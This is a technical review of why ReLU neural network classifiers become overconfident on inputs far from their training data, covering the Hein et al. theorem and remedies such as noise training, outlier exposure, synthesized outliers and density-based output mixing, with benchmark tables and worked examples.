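# Remedies for overconfident predictions of ReLU networks far from their training data

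## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from their training data

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class in a fixed list. Many such networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As an input to a ReLU classifier moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the probability of one class approaches 1, even though no training example is nearby to support it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced this well-known defect to the architecture and proved that it appears under very mild conditions. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, which offer quite different guarantees.

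The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, its logit. A function known as softmax turns the K logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The classifier's confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. It is at least 1/K, and equals 1/K only when every class has the same probability.

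Confidence matters most when an input belongs to none of the classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a double task: sort familiar inputs into the known classes, and flag inputs that differ in meaning from all of them. The simplest detector accepts an input if the confidence is above some threshold and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this works surprisingly well across images, text and speech, even though the probabilities themselves can be absurd. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. (Their network used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so confident predictions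 on noise are not peculiar to ReLUs.)

### Three measures of confidence on unfamiliar inputs

- Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the confidence averaged over a dataset. On OOD data it should be low, ideally 1/K.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%. Below 50% the order runs backwards, and outliers tend to get the higher confidence.
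- FPR@95 is a false positive rate. Set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs; FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through as well.

The measures can give very different impressions of the same network. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. MMC was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on the house numbers. AUROC was fairly high at 85.0%, but FPR@95 was 78.3%, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78.3% of the house numbers. AUROC can also be high when the network is very confident on unfamiliar inputs, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise test, average confidence on the noise was 91%, but AUROC was 90% because real digits mostly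 scored even higher.

These baseline figures have changed little. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 88.2% for the confidence of conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against SVHN, and 86.1% against CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10's. The SVHN figure had a standard deviation of about 3 points across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, so an advantage of a point or two in a single run means little.

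### A ReLU network is affine on finitely many polytopes

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector of offsets, and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. For a given input x, every hidden unit is therefore either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs zero). Now hold that on/off pattern fixed. The ReLUs turn into plain multiplications by 1 or 0, and the whole network collapses into a single affine function, i.e. a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

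f(z) = Vz + a, with V = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ Σ⁽ᴸ⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ Σ⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

The W's are the weight matrices of the L hidden layers and the output layer, and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. V has one row v_k for each class k, and a_k is that class's offset.

An input shares the on/off pattern of x if each hidden unit's value before the ReLU stays on the same side of zero. This gives one linear inequality per hidden unit, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope (a convex set with flat sides) called a linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so it has finitely many linear regions. Together they cover all of input space, and finitely many bounded polytopes cannot do that, so some of the regions must be unbounded.

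Hein and colleagues note that convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure. So does the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The description therefore covers most image classifiers of the 2010s.

### The theorem and its proof

Scaling an input x by a factor α moves it along the ray from the origin through x. The theorem states that if no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α tends to infinity. This is usually called asymptotic overconfidence.

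1. *The ray ends up in one region for good.* Suppose it left a region and came back later. The region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between the two visits, and the ray never left. Each region therefore meets the ray in one unbroken stretch at most. There are finitely many regions, so there is a last stretch, and that one never ends.

2. *In that last region the logit gaps grow linearly.* The logit of class k at αx is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the inner product of the class's row with the input. Let k* be the class with the largest inner product. Its lead over any other class l is α⟨v_k* − v_l, x⟩ + a_k* − a_l. The first term grows in proportion to α and the offsets stay fixed, so every lead eventually turns positive and then grows without limit.

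3. *Softmax turns unlimited leads into certainty.* Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_k*) gives p_k* = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over l)), with the sum running over all the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, which leaves 1.

Suppose there are two classes, no offsets, and a gap between their logits that grows by 0.5 per unit of scale. At scale 1 the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. At scale 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. At scale 20 the confidence is 0.99995. An offset only delays this rise. If the offset puts the same class 3 behind at scale 0, the two logits are equal at scale 6 and the confidence in that class reaches 0.993 at scale 16. Adding classes also delays the rise. With ten classes, and a lead of 0.5 per unit over each of the other nine, the confidence is 0.15 at scale 1 and 0.94 at scale 10, and it passes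 0.999 before scale 20.

The proof does not use the training data. The result concerns points far from the data only because a ray eventually leaves any bounded dataset. The winning class can differ from the one the network predicts at x, because it depends only on the slopes in the outermost region. The ray does not have to start at the origin. A ray that starts at a photograph and goes in a direction n also ends in a single region, where the slopes are ⟨v_k, n⟩.

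We should therefore not expect more data of the same kind to help. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) supports this with a comparison of several methods for two-class problems, all fairly well calibrated on familiar data. On OOD data, every fully connected ReLU network gave extreme probabilities, while two nonparametric Bayesian models gave probabilities around 0.5. The ReLU networks' uncertainty stayed low or zero however large the training set was.

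### How far the premises hold

If the two leading classes had identical rows in V, the gap between their scores would stay fixed at the difference of their offsets, and confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues thought identical rows "hardly imaginable" for a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and added that nobody knew how to enforce them in training.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested several CIFAR-10 classifiers on inputs that moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions. Far from the images, all but two classifiers approached full confidence, even those that started with low confidence. One exception was their own method, ProoD, whose modified architecture prevents the problem. The other was GOOD, a classifier from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust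 Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that is trained to have low confidence around outliers. In every outer region that Meinke and colleagues examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off. V, the matrix that multiplies the input in such a region, is then all zeros, so its rows are identical and the logits stay constant as the input moves further out. GOOD's training does not guarantee this, and Meinke and colleagues point out that GOOD may still become overconfident in a direction they did not try.

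"Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. These directions lie on finitely many flat surfaces through the origin, so a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them. The theorem establishes the limit that confidence approaches but not the rate, which can be slow in directions close to these surfaces. In such a direction, the gap might be 0.005 per unit of scale instead of 0.5, and confidence would then reach 0.993 only at scale 1,000.

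Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, adapted the result to a case more natural for medical records and other tables of numbers, where one feature becomes extreme and the rest stay fixed. This version needs stronger premises, namely that the outer region's matrix has no zero entries and that the column for the growing feature has no repeated entries. A decision boundary parallel to the feature's axis breaks the first condition, because moving along the boundary doesn't change the prediction. In a two-dimensional toy problem, about 6.3% of the points they plotted had a matrix containing a zero, and all of those points were in a single outer region. They left open the cases of discrete features, which can't grow to infinity, and networks with GELUs.

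### Images confined to [0,1]

The assumption that fails most often in practice is that the domain is unbounded. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25. In the two-class example, that raises the confidence only from 0.62 to 0.65. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but they found that scaling up noise images and then clipping them to the valid range can produce high confidence in ordinary networks.

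The theorem therefore leaves open whether an animal classifier will be confident when shown a photograph of a car. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) doubt that a digit with magnified pixel intensity should count as an outlier, and note that checking whether an input is within the permitted range is trivial. They think "far" should mean an unfamiliar kind of image. Under that definition, some evidence suggests that networks become less confident far from their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images become less familiar, predictions often move towards the overall class frequencies, which is a cautious answer.

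The theorem implies that to prove a ReLU image classifier becomes uncertain away from the data, one must use the bounds of the image range, change the architecture, or show that the premise about rows fails. The theorem applies directly to inputs with no natural bounds, where large scaling factors are plausible. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be off by a factor of a thousand.

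### Why temperature scaling and a reject option do not help

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues advocated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is the standard correction for overconfident probabilities on familiar data. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities less extreme. Practitioners pick T after training by minimising the cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p for the correct class) on a separate set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this problem is convex in 1/T and therefore easy to solve. They also prove that raising the temperature always increases uncertainty, as measured by entropy, and never changes the ranking of the classes.

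A finite temperature T does not change the limit. In the two-class example, the gap at scale α becomes 0.5α/T, which still grows without bound. With T = 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at scale 20 instead of 10; with T = 100, it does so at scale 1,000. Only an infinite temperature gives a uniform prediction, and it does so for every input, including familiar ones. The labelled examples used to fit T come from the same source as the training data, so the fit takes no account of distant inputs. If the classifier gets every one of those examples right, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so fitting T pushes all confidences up.

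Matrix scaling, which is more flexible than temperature scaling, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds offsets. The scaled logits are still piecewise affine, so the theorem applies to them too. Temperature scaling could keep the confidence from approaching 1 only if the temperature depended on the input and grew along the ray at least as fast as the logit gaps.

A reject option is a rule that withholds the prediction when confidence falls below a threshold. In the example, inputs pass a threshold of 0.99 from scale 9.2 onwards. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 moves that point to scale 18.4 and rejects many more legitimate inputs. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these distant inputs. This is right for the probabilities but slightly too strong if "output" includes the logits. The gaps between logits grow without limit, so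 a rule that rejected abnormally large gaps would eventually catch the scaled inputs, though it would miss outliers with ordinary-looking logits.

### Four claims that a remedy can make

Papers in this field tend to announce that a method "fixes" overconfidence, and the word can stand for any of four claims.

- Low confidence on sampled outliers. Confidence is low, on average, over some collection of OOD inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) gives the usual training version, a penalty equal to the expected confidence on stand-in outliers, which may be noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes or pictures from unrelated datasets.
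- A limit below 1. As α grows, the confidence at αx tends to something less than 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) makes a claim of this type for networks that treat their weights as uncertain. The limit need not be anywhere near uniform, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out, and a limit of 0.99 would satisfy the claim.
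- A uniform limit. As α grows, the confidence tends to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues prove this for ProoD, under a condition that held in every case they checked. Hein and colleagues had already shown that radial basis function networks, an older design that scores distance to the training points, become nearly uniform far away.
- An upper bound over a whole region, or certificate. For every input in a stated set, typically all images that differ from a given outlier by at most ε in each pixel, the confidence is provably no higher than some number. Attacks on a classifier can only show that a bad input exists. A certificate shows that none does, within its region.

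A uniform limit is of course also a limit below 1. But none of the first three claims implies a certificate, and a network with a single input t and two classes is enough to show it. Let the training data lie between −2 and 2, and let the logit gap outside that range be

10 × [ReLU(t − 4) − 2 ReLU(t − 5) + ReLU(t − 6)].

Outside the training range, the gap between the two classes' logits is zero except for a triangular spike, which rises from 0 at t = 4 to 10 at t = 5 and falls back to 0 at t = 6. The confidence is exactly 0.5, the uniform value, at sampled outliers −7, −3, 3, 7 and 12, and also as t goes to infinity in either direction. This limit is consistent with the theorem because the two logits have the same slope in each outer region. But the confidence at t = 5 is 0.99995, so no useful upper bound holds over the interval from 4 to 6.

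Real classifiers have many such spikes. Meinke and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform predictions on a large and varied set of unrelated images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way had an AUROC of 97.3% against SVHN, a set of house-number images. When an attack was allowed to change each pixel of those images by at most 0.01, the AUROC fell to 0.0%.

A certificate doesn't imply the limits either. If we flatten the spike in the one-input network and let the gap grow by 0.5 per unit from t = 8 onwards, a bound of 0.5 holds everywhere from t = 3 to t = 8, but the confidence still tends to 1 as t increases.

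## Training for low confidence on noise and outlier images

The simplest remedies keep the network's architecture and add training inputs that belong to none of the classes. They train the network to assign equal probability to every class on these inputs. The remedies differ mainly in where the added inputs come from.

### CEDA and ACET: training on noise

Hein and colleagues used noise. Their confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) minimises a sum of two losses:

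[average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images x] + λ × [average of log max_k p_k(z) over noise images z]

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy, where y is the correct class of x. The right-hand term is the logarithm of the confidence on noise. It equals 0 when the network is certain and −log K when the prediction is uniform, so minimising it lowers the confidence. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

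Random images almost never look like a digit or a frog, so the two terms rarely conflict. Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred the images to give them some large-scale structure and stretched the contrast back to the full range from 0 to 1.

CEDA lowers the confidence at the noise images it samples, but a narrow spike of confidence can survive between them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore replaces the confidence at z with the highest confidence anywhere near z:

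λ × [average over z of max log max_k p_k(u)], where the outer maximum runs over all u that differ from z by at most ε in each pixel

Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3, a wide radius for pixels that range from 0 to 1. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so ACET approximates it by gradient steps. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and an equal number of smoothed noise images (λ = 1), so that noise makes up half of the enlarged batch.
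2. For each noise image, compute how the confidence changes with each pixel, and move the pixels a small step (0.0075) in the direction that raises it. Undo any change larger than 0.3. Repeat this 40 times, which is just enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its permitted range.
3. Compute both losses, using the worst point found near each noise image, and update the weights once.

Hein and colleagues say only that ACET takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training, which runs the same kind of search around labelled images. Counting passes through the network gives a rough figure. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per labelled image. CEDA needs two of each, because it adds a noise image for every labelled image. ACET needs 42 of each, because its search adds 40 more. Its actual computation is somewhat less than 42 times that of ordinary training,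 since the search does not need gradients for the weights. Neither method adds computation after training.

### What noise training achieved in 2019

Hein and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 in all three ways. For the "adversarial noise" in the table, they altered noise to maximise the network's confidence, staying within the same radius as in training but taking 200 steps instead of 40.

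| CIFAR-10 classifier | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC on noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MMC on adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| MMC on SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| MMC on CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| AUROC against SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

On noise both methods reach the uniform value of 0.1, and they do so without hurting accuracy. The row for adversarial noise justifies ACET's extra cost, because CEDA's network is still almost certain at points close to noise images on which it is perfectly uncertain. (Later, stronger attacks near outlier images did find points where ACET is confident.)

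The improvement on house numbers is more surprising, since neither method used them in training. FPR@95 fell from 78.3% to 14.6% with CEDA and 11.8% with ACET. But it did not change on CIFAR-100, classroom photographs or a subset of ImageNet. Training on noise seems to make a network less confident on images that lack the structure of its training data, and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much of that structure. Results from the other training sets fit this reading. For a classifier trained on house numbers, confidence on classrooms fell from 0.722 with plain training to 0.148 with ACET. A classifier of handwritten digits was still fairly confident on handwritten letters, at 0.752 with ACET compared with 0.821 with plain training.

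### The scaling test

Asymptotic overconfidence follows from the architecture, so networks trained with ACET should have it too. To check, Hein and colleagues searched for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply each of 10,000 random noise images for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 for the plain network and 45.3 for ACET. On SVHN it rose from 28.1 to 49.8, and on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. On MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, so the ACET network's logits must have had almost identical slopes far from the data.

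Among scaled images clipped to the valid pixel range, the share that got more than 95% confidence from the CIFAR-100 classifier fell from 99.8% with plain training to zero with ACET. ACET therefore eliminated the problem on these images inside the pixel range but made no difference to the scaling factor outside it.

The penalty depends only on the network's outputs at and near the noise images, while the limit along a ray depends on the slopes in the outermost linear region, which may begin much farther out. Even if training flattens those slopes, confidence stays low along the whole ray only if they are exactly equal. For example, suppose there are two classes with no offsets, and training cuts the growth of the logit gap from 0.5 per unit of scale to 0.01. The confidence at scale 1 is then 0.5025, and the penalty is close to its minimum. But the network still reaches 99.9% confidence, which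 requires a gap of about 6.9, at scale 690 instead of 14.

Adding noise at scale 1,000 to the training set would only move the overconfidence to larger scales. Any bounded set of outliers has the same limitation, however realistic they are. Training may happen to flatten the network's output in the outer regions, as it did for GOOD, but a low loss does not guarantee this. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture can resolve the problem.

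### Outlier exposure: real images instead of noise

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed to train on real images from unrelated sources. Their penalty on an outlier x′ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

Like CEDA's penalty, outlier exposure's penalty is lowest for a uniform prediction, but it acts more strongly on outliers that the network classifies with high confidence. The derivative with respect to the largest logit is 1 − p for CEDA's penalty and p − 1/K for outlier exposure's, where p is the confidence and K is the number of classes. If a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.999 on an outlier, these derivatives are 0.001 and 0.899, so CEDA's penalty does very little to lower the confidence of a prediction that is already nearly certain.

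For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing all CIFAR images. They trained a finished classifier for another ten epochs with λ = 0.5. This used only about 1% of the collection, and a fixed set of 50,000 pictures worked nearly as well. The method takes little compute because it has no inner search.

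Averaged over a range of test outliers, AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The method also worked on text, raising AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier of film reviews.

When training images with added noise served as artificial outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary, raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for outlier detection only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network with real images as outliers raised it to 97.2%.

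Outlier exposure is still a strong baseline on small images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached an average AUROC of 97.5% for CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% for the confidence of an ordinary network. On ImageNet-1K the improvement was smaller, from 76.7% to 81.6%, and FPR@95 was still 61.9%. Some of that improvement may come from the additional training, which also raised accuracy on familiar images from 68.7% to 75.9%. A distance score computed from the original network, which was trained without outliers, did better, with an AUROC of 88.1%.

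### How much depends on the outliers chosen

The usual objection to outlier exposure is that somebody has to choose the outliers. The loss itself shows why this matters. Let d_in(x) and d_out(x) be the densities of training images and outliers at x, and let π_k(x) be the true probability of class k there. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction that minimises the loss is

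p_k(x) = [d_in(x) π_k(x) + λ d_out(x)/K] / [d_in(x) + λ d_out(x)]

Where only outliers occur, the formula gives 1/K. Where neither kind of image occurs, it gives 0/0, and the loss does not constrain the prediction. Whether the network is uncertain about a new type of outlier then depends on how it generalises.

The formula also applies when the outlier collection contains familiar classes by mistake. If a clear image of a dog is equally likely to appear in the training set and the outlier set, then with ten classes and λ = 0.5 the best prediction gives "dog" a probability of only (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) reports that such contamination degrades detection. Because cleaning a very large collection is laborious, it proposes a modified penalty that tolerates the contamination.

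Hendrycks and colleagues were optimistic that training on one kind of outlier would generalise to others. Using photographs of natural scenes as training outliers helped a house-number classifier flag emojis, which look nothing like those photographs. They also found that the variety of training outliers matters. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10's ten classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved noticeably when the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but barely when it rose from 30 to 50.

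Outlier exposure has worked less well in larger tests. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), it raised the average AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers from 93.4% to 98.6%, but it made detection worse for a ResNet-50 on larger images, with each input scored by its largest logit. The ResNet-50's average AUROC for detecting unseen classes was 84.1% with plain training, 80.8% with outlier exposure using pictures of places, and 71.1% with outlier exposure using 15 million general photographs. Detection got worse as the distance between the test outliers and the training outliers grew. In the small benchmarks, the images most similar to a test outlier tended to be in the outlier training set, so some of the gains may reflect a chance similarity between the two collections. The emoji results show that a close match isn't always necessary, but detecting outliers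 is easy for a house-number classifier.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained with a related method, which adds an "unknown" class instead of aiming for a uniform prediction. The network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknowns. It then classified bottles and cans as unknown, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

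The same work tested ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most outlier sets, though not for handwritten digits. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures and photographs from other datasets. OOD benchmarks do not measure this drop. A user would normally want a blurred picture of a dog to be classified correctly, but if it resembles the outlier collection more than the training set, the penalty pushes its prediction towards uniform too.

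This dependence remains when inputs are scored differently. Shen and colleagues fit one low-dimensional subspace to the features of the training images and another to those of the outliers, then compare how well each reconstructs a new input. With a broad outlier collection, their method raised AUROC on ImageNet-1K to 91.1%. When they trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as outliers, its AUROC was 80.8%, below the 85.8% of standard outlier exposure, although its FPR@95 was lower. Their score replaces the network's confidence, so these results do not establish that the class probabilities became less confident.

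### Outliers made to order

Some methods generate outliers, since good ones can be hard to find. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), from 2022, generates features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws outliers from the thin tails. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that real outliers need not follow a Gaussian. Their method starts at the centre of a class and moves in a direction in which its features hardly vary, stopping where the point's strangeness is between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out familiar examples. They report better detection than earlier methods on near OOD, such as unseen breeds of a familiar animal. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also draws virtual outliers, using a sampling method borrowed from statistical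 physics.

VOS and the method of Karzanov and Detyniecki both train the network to separate outliers by their energy, −log Σ_k exp(f_k), but this does not necessarily make the network less confident on them. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so a network can give outliers a distinctive energy and still classify them with high confidence.

Other methods make whole images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, push the features of training images just across a decision boundary and decode them into pictures. On CIFAR-100 they cut the average FPR@95 from 40.31%, for the best earlier method, to 10.67%. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD* (unrelated to the certified classifier of the same name), use the classifier's gradients to steer the diffusion process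 towards images with high energy or unusual features. Steering too weakly gives images indistinguishable from familiar ones, while steering too strongly gives images so easy to separate that the classifier learns only a loose boundary. Gao and colleagues therefore mix images from 25 settings rather than choose a single strength. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies the idea to object detectors, which learn the generated objects as one extra class.

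The most useful comparison for confidence itself comes from *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, published in January 2026. Its method, OTIS, makes images that lie between training images:

1. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a short code, from which it can rebuild the image.
2. An optimal transport problem divides the space of codes into cells, one per training image. Each cell gets an equal share of a uniform distribution, and the division minimises the average squared distance from a point to the code of its cell.
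3. At the border between two cells, the assigned code jumps from one training image's code to another's. OTIS keeps the 10% of borders where the two codes point in the most different directions.
4. It blends the codes on either side of these borders and decodes the blends into images, which often look like a mixture of two classes. They make up half of each training batch, with the uniform prediction as their target.

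For ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the comparison gave these results:

| | Plain | CEDA | ACET | VOS | OTIS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC on SVHN | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.132 | 0.558 |
| MMC on CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.809 |
| MMC on uniform noise | 0.875 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.807 | 0.100 | 0.262 |
| MMC on adversarial noise | 0.989 | 0.430 | 0.100 | 0.956 | 0.264 | 0.912 |
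| AUROC against SVHN | 91.3% | 92.6% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 88.4% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Test error | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 6.8% |

OTIS reduces confidence on house numbers almost to the uniform value, and it is the only method here that lowers confidence much on CIFAR-100. Yet its AUROC against CIFAR-100 is slightly below that of the plain network, because confidence must also have fallen on some of the familiar images. It also raises test error from 5.8% to 7.5%. VOS, which trains the energy, lowers confidence only modestly on the inputs in the table, although on a second kind of noise its MMC was 0.514, compared with 0.856 for the plain network.

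The table also gives reason for caution about the 2019 results. ACET's MMC on house numbers was 0.263 in 2019 but is 0.822 in this table, barely below the plain network's. CEDA's rose from 0.327 to 0.716. The networks and training settings differed, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Even on noise, the table only partly reproduces the earlier results. Both methods had an MMC of 0.100 on uniform noise, but on the second kind of noise CEDA's was 0.605 and ACET's was 0.647.

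Training on noise made almost no difference on ImageNet. On OpenImage-O, a varied collection of unfamiliar photographs, a plain ResNet-50 had an MMC of 0.438, compared with 0.444 for CEDA and 0.430 for ACET. OTIS lowered it to 0.350. But across five outlier datasets, OTIS's FPR@95 was at most four points lower than the plain network's and stayed between 49% and 69%. Test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%.

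## Changing the output so that confidence must fall to uniform

Training on outliers leaves the slopes in the outermost linear regions unconstrained, so two methods change the formula that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) mixes the softmax with a uniform prediction, whose share grows with distance from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an outlier class whose logit eventually outgrows all the others as that distance grows. Both methods still train on outlier images.

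### Mixing the softmax with a uniform prediction

Meinke and Hein call their method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). Alongside the classifier, it fits a density d_in to the training images and a density d_out to a collection of outliers. The probability of class k is

p_k(x) = [d_in(x) s_k(x) + λ d_out(x)/K] / [d_in(x) + λ d_out(x)]

where s_k is the ordinary softmax probability and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The prediction is close to the softmax where d_in is much larger than d_out, and close to uniform where d_out is much larger. Mixing never changes the ranking of the classes, because it shrinks all the softmax probabilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each.

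The formula has the same form as the ideal prediction under outlier exposure, which *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) also derives. Outlier exposure leaves that prediction undetermined where neither kind of image occurs. CCU avoids this gap by computing each density explicitly as a mixture of 100 Gaussians, which is positive everywhere.

Since s_k is at most 1, the confidence can be no higher than

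(r + 1/K) / (r + 1), with r = d_in(x) / (λ d_out(x))

If r tends to zero, this cap tends to 1/K, however certain the softmax becomes. A Gaussian of width σ falls off as exp(−distance²/2σ²), so far enough away, a wide one exceeds a narrow one by any factor. CCU therefore requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every training Gaussian. Equal widths are not enough, because with one Gaussian of each kind and different centres, r grows without limit in about half of all directions. During training, Meinke and Hein raise any outlier width below twice the largest training width.

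Suppose the input x is one-dimensional, there are ten classes and λ = 1. Let both densities be Gaussians centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for the training data and 2 for the outliers. Then r = 2 exp(−3x²/8). At x = 2, r is 0.446, so the confidence is at most 0.546/1.446 = 0.38. At x = 4 it is at most 0.104, barely above the uniform value of 0.1.

The cap is only 0.70 at x = 0, so in one dimension CCU also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. This reduction vanishes in high dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and with the same widths in that many dimensions, typical training points lie about 55 from the centre, while the two densities are equal at a distance of about 75. The cap drops from above 0.99 to nearly 0.1 between distances of 75.2 and 75.5.

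### How far away the guarantee begins

CCU's theorem gives an explicit distance. Let z be the input and x* the nearest training point. Take the training Gaussian whose centre μ is closest to z in units of its own width σ, and the outlier Gaussian, with centre ν and width θ, that has the lowest value at z. Write Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, let A be the sum of the peak heights of the training Gaussians, and let B be the peak height of that outlier Gaussian. The confidence at z is at most (1 + ε)/K if

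dist(z, x*) ≥ dist(x*, μ) + dist(μ, ν) × (2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ √( (2/Δ) log[(K − 1)A / (ελB)] )

The terms on the right account for the gap between the training point and its Gaussian, the offset between the two Gaussians, and the distance needed for the wider Gaussian to outweigh the narrower one. In the one-dimensional example, with a training point at 0, the first two terms are zero. For a confidence of at most 0.11 (ε = 0.1), the last is 3.72. Meinke and Hein's printed formula omits the 2 in front of 1/Δ inside the root, although their proof requires it. Without it, the distance would be 2.63, and the confidence there can still be 0.22.

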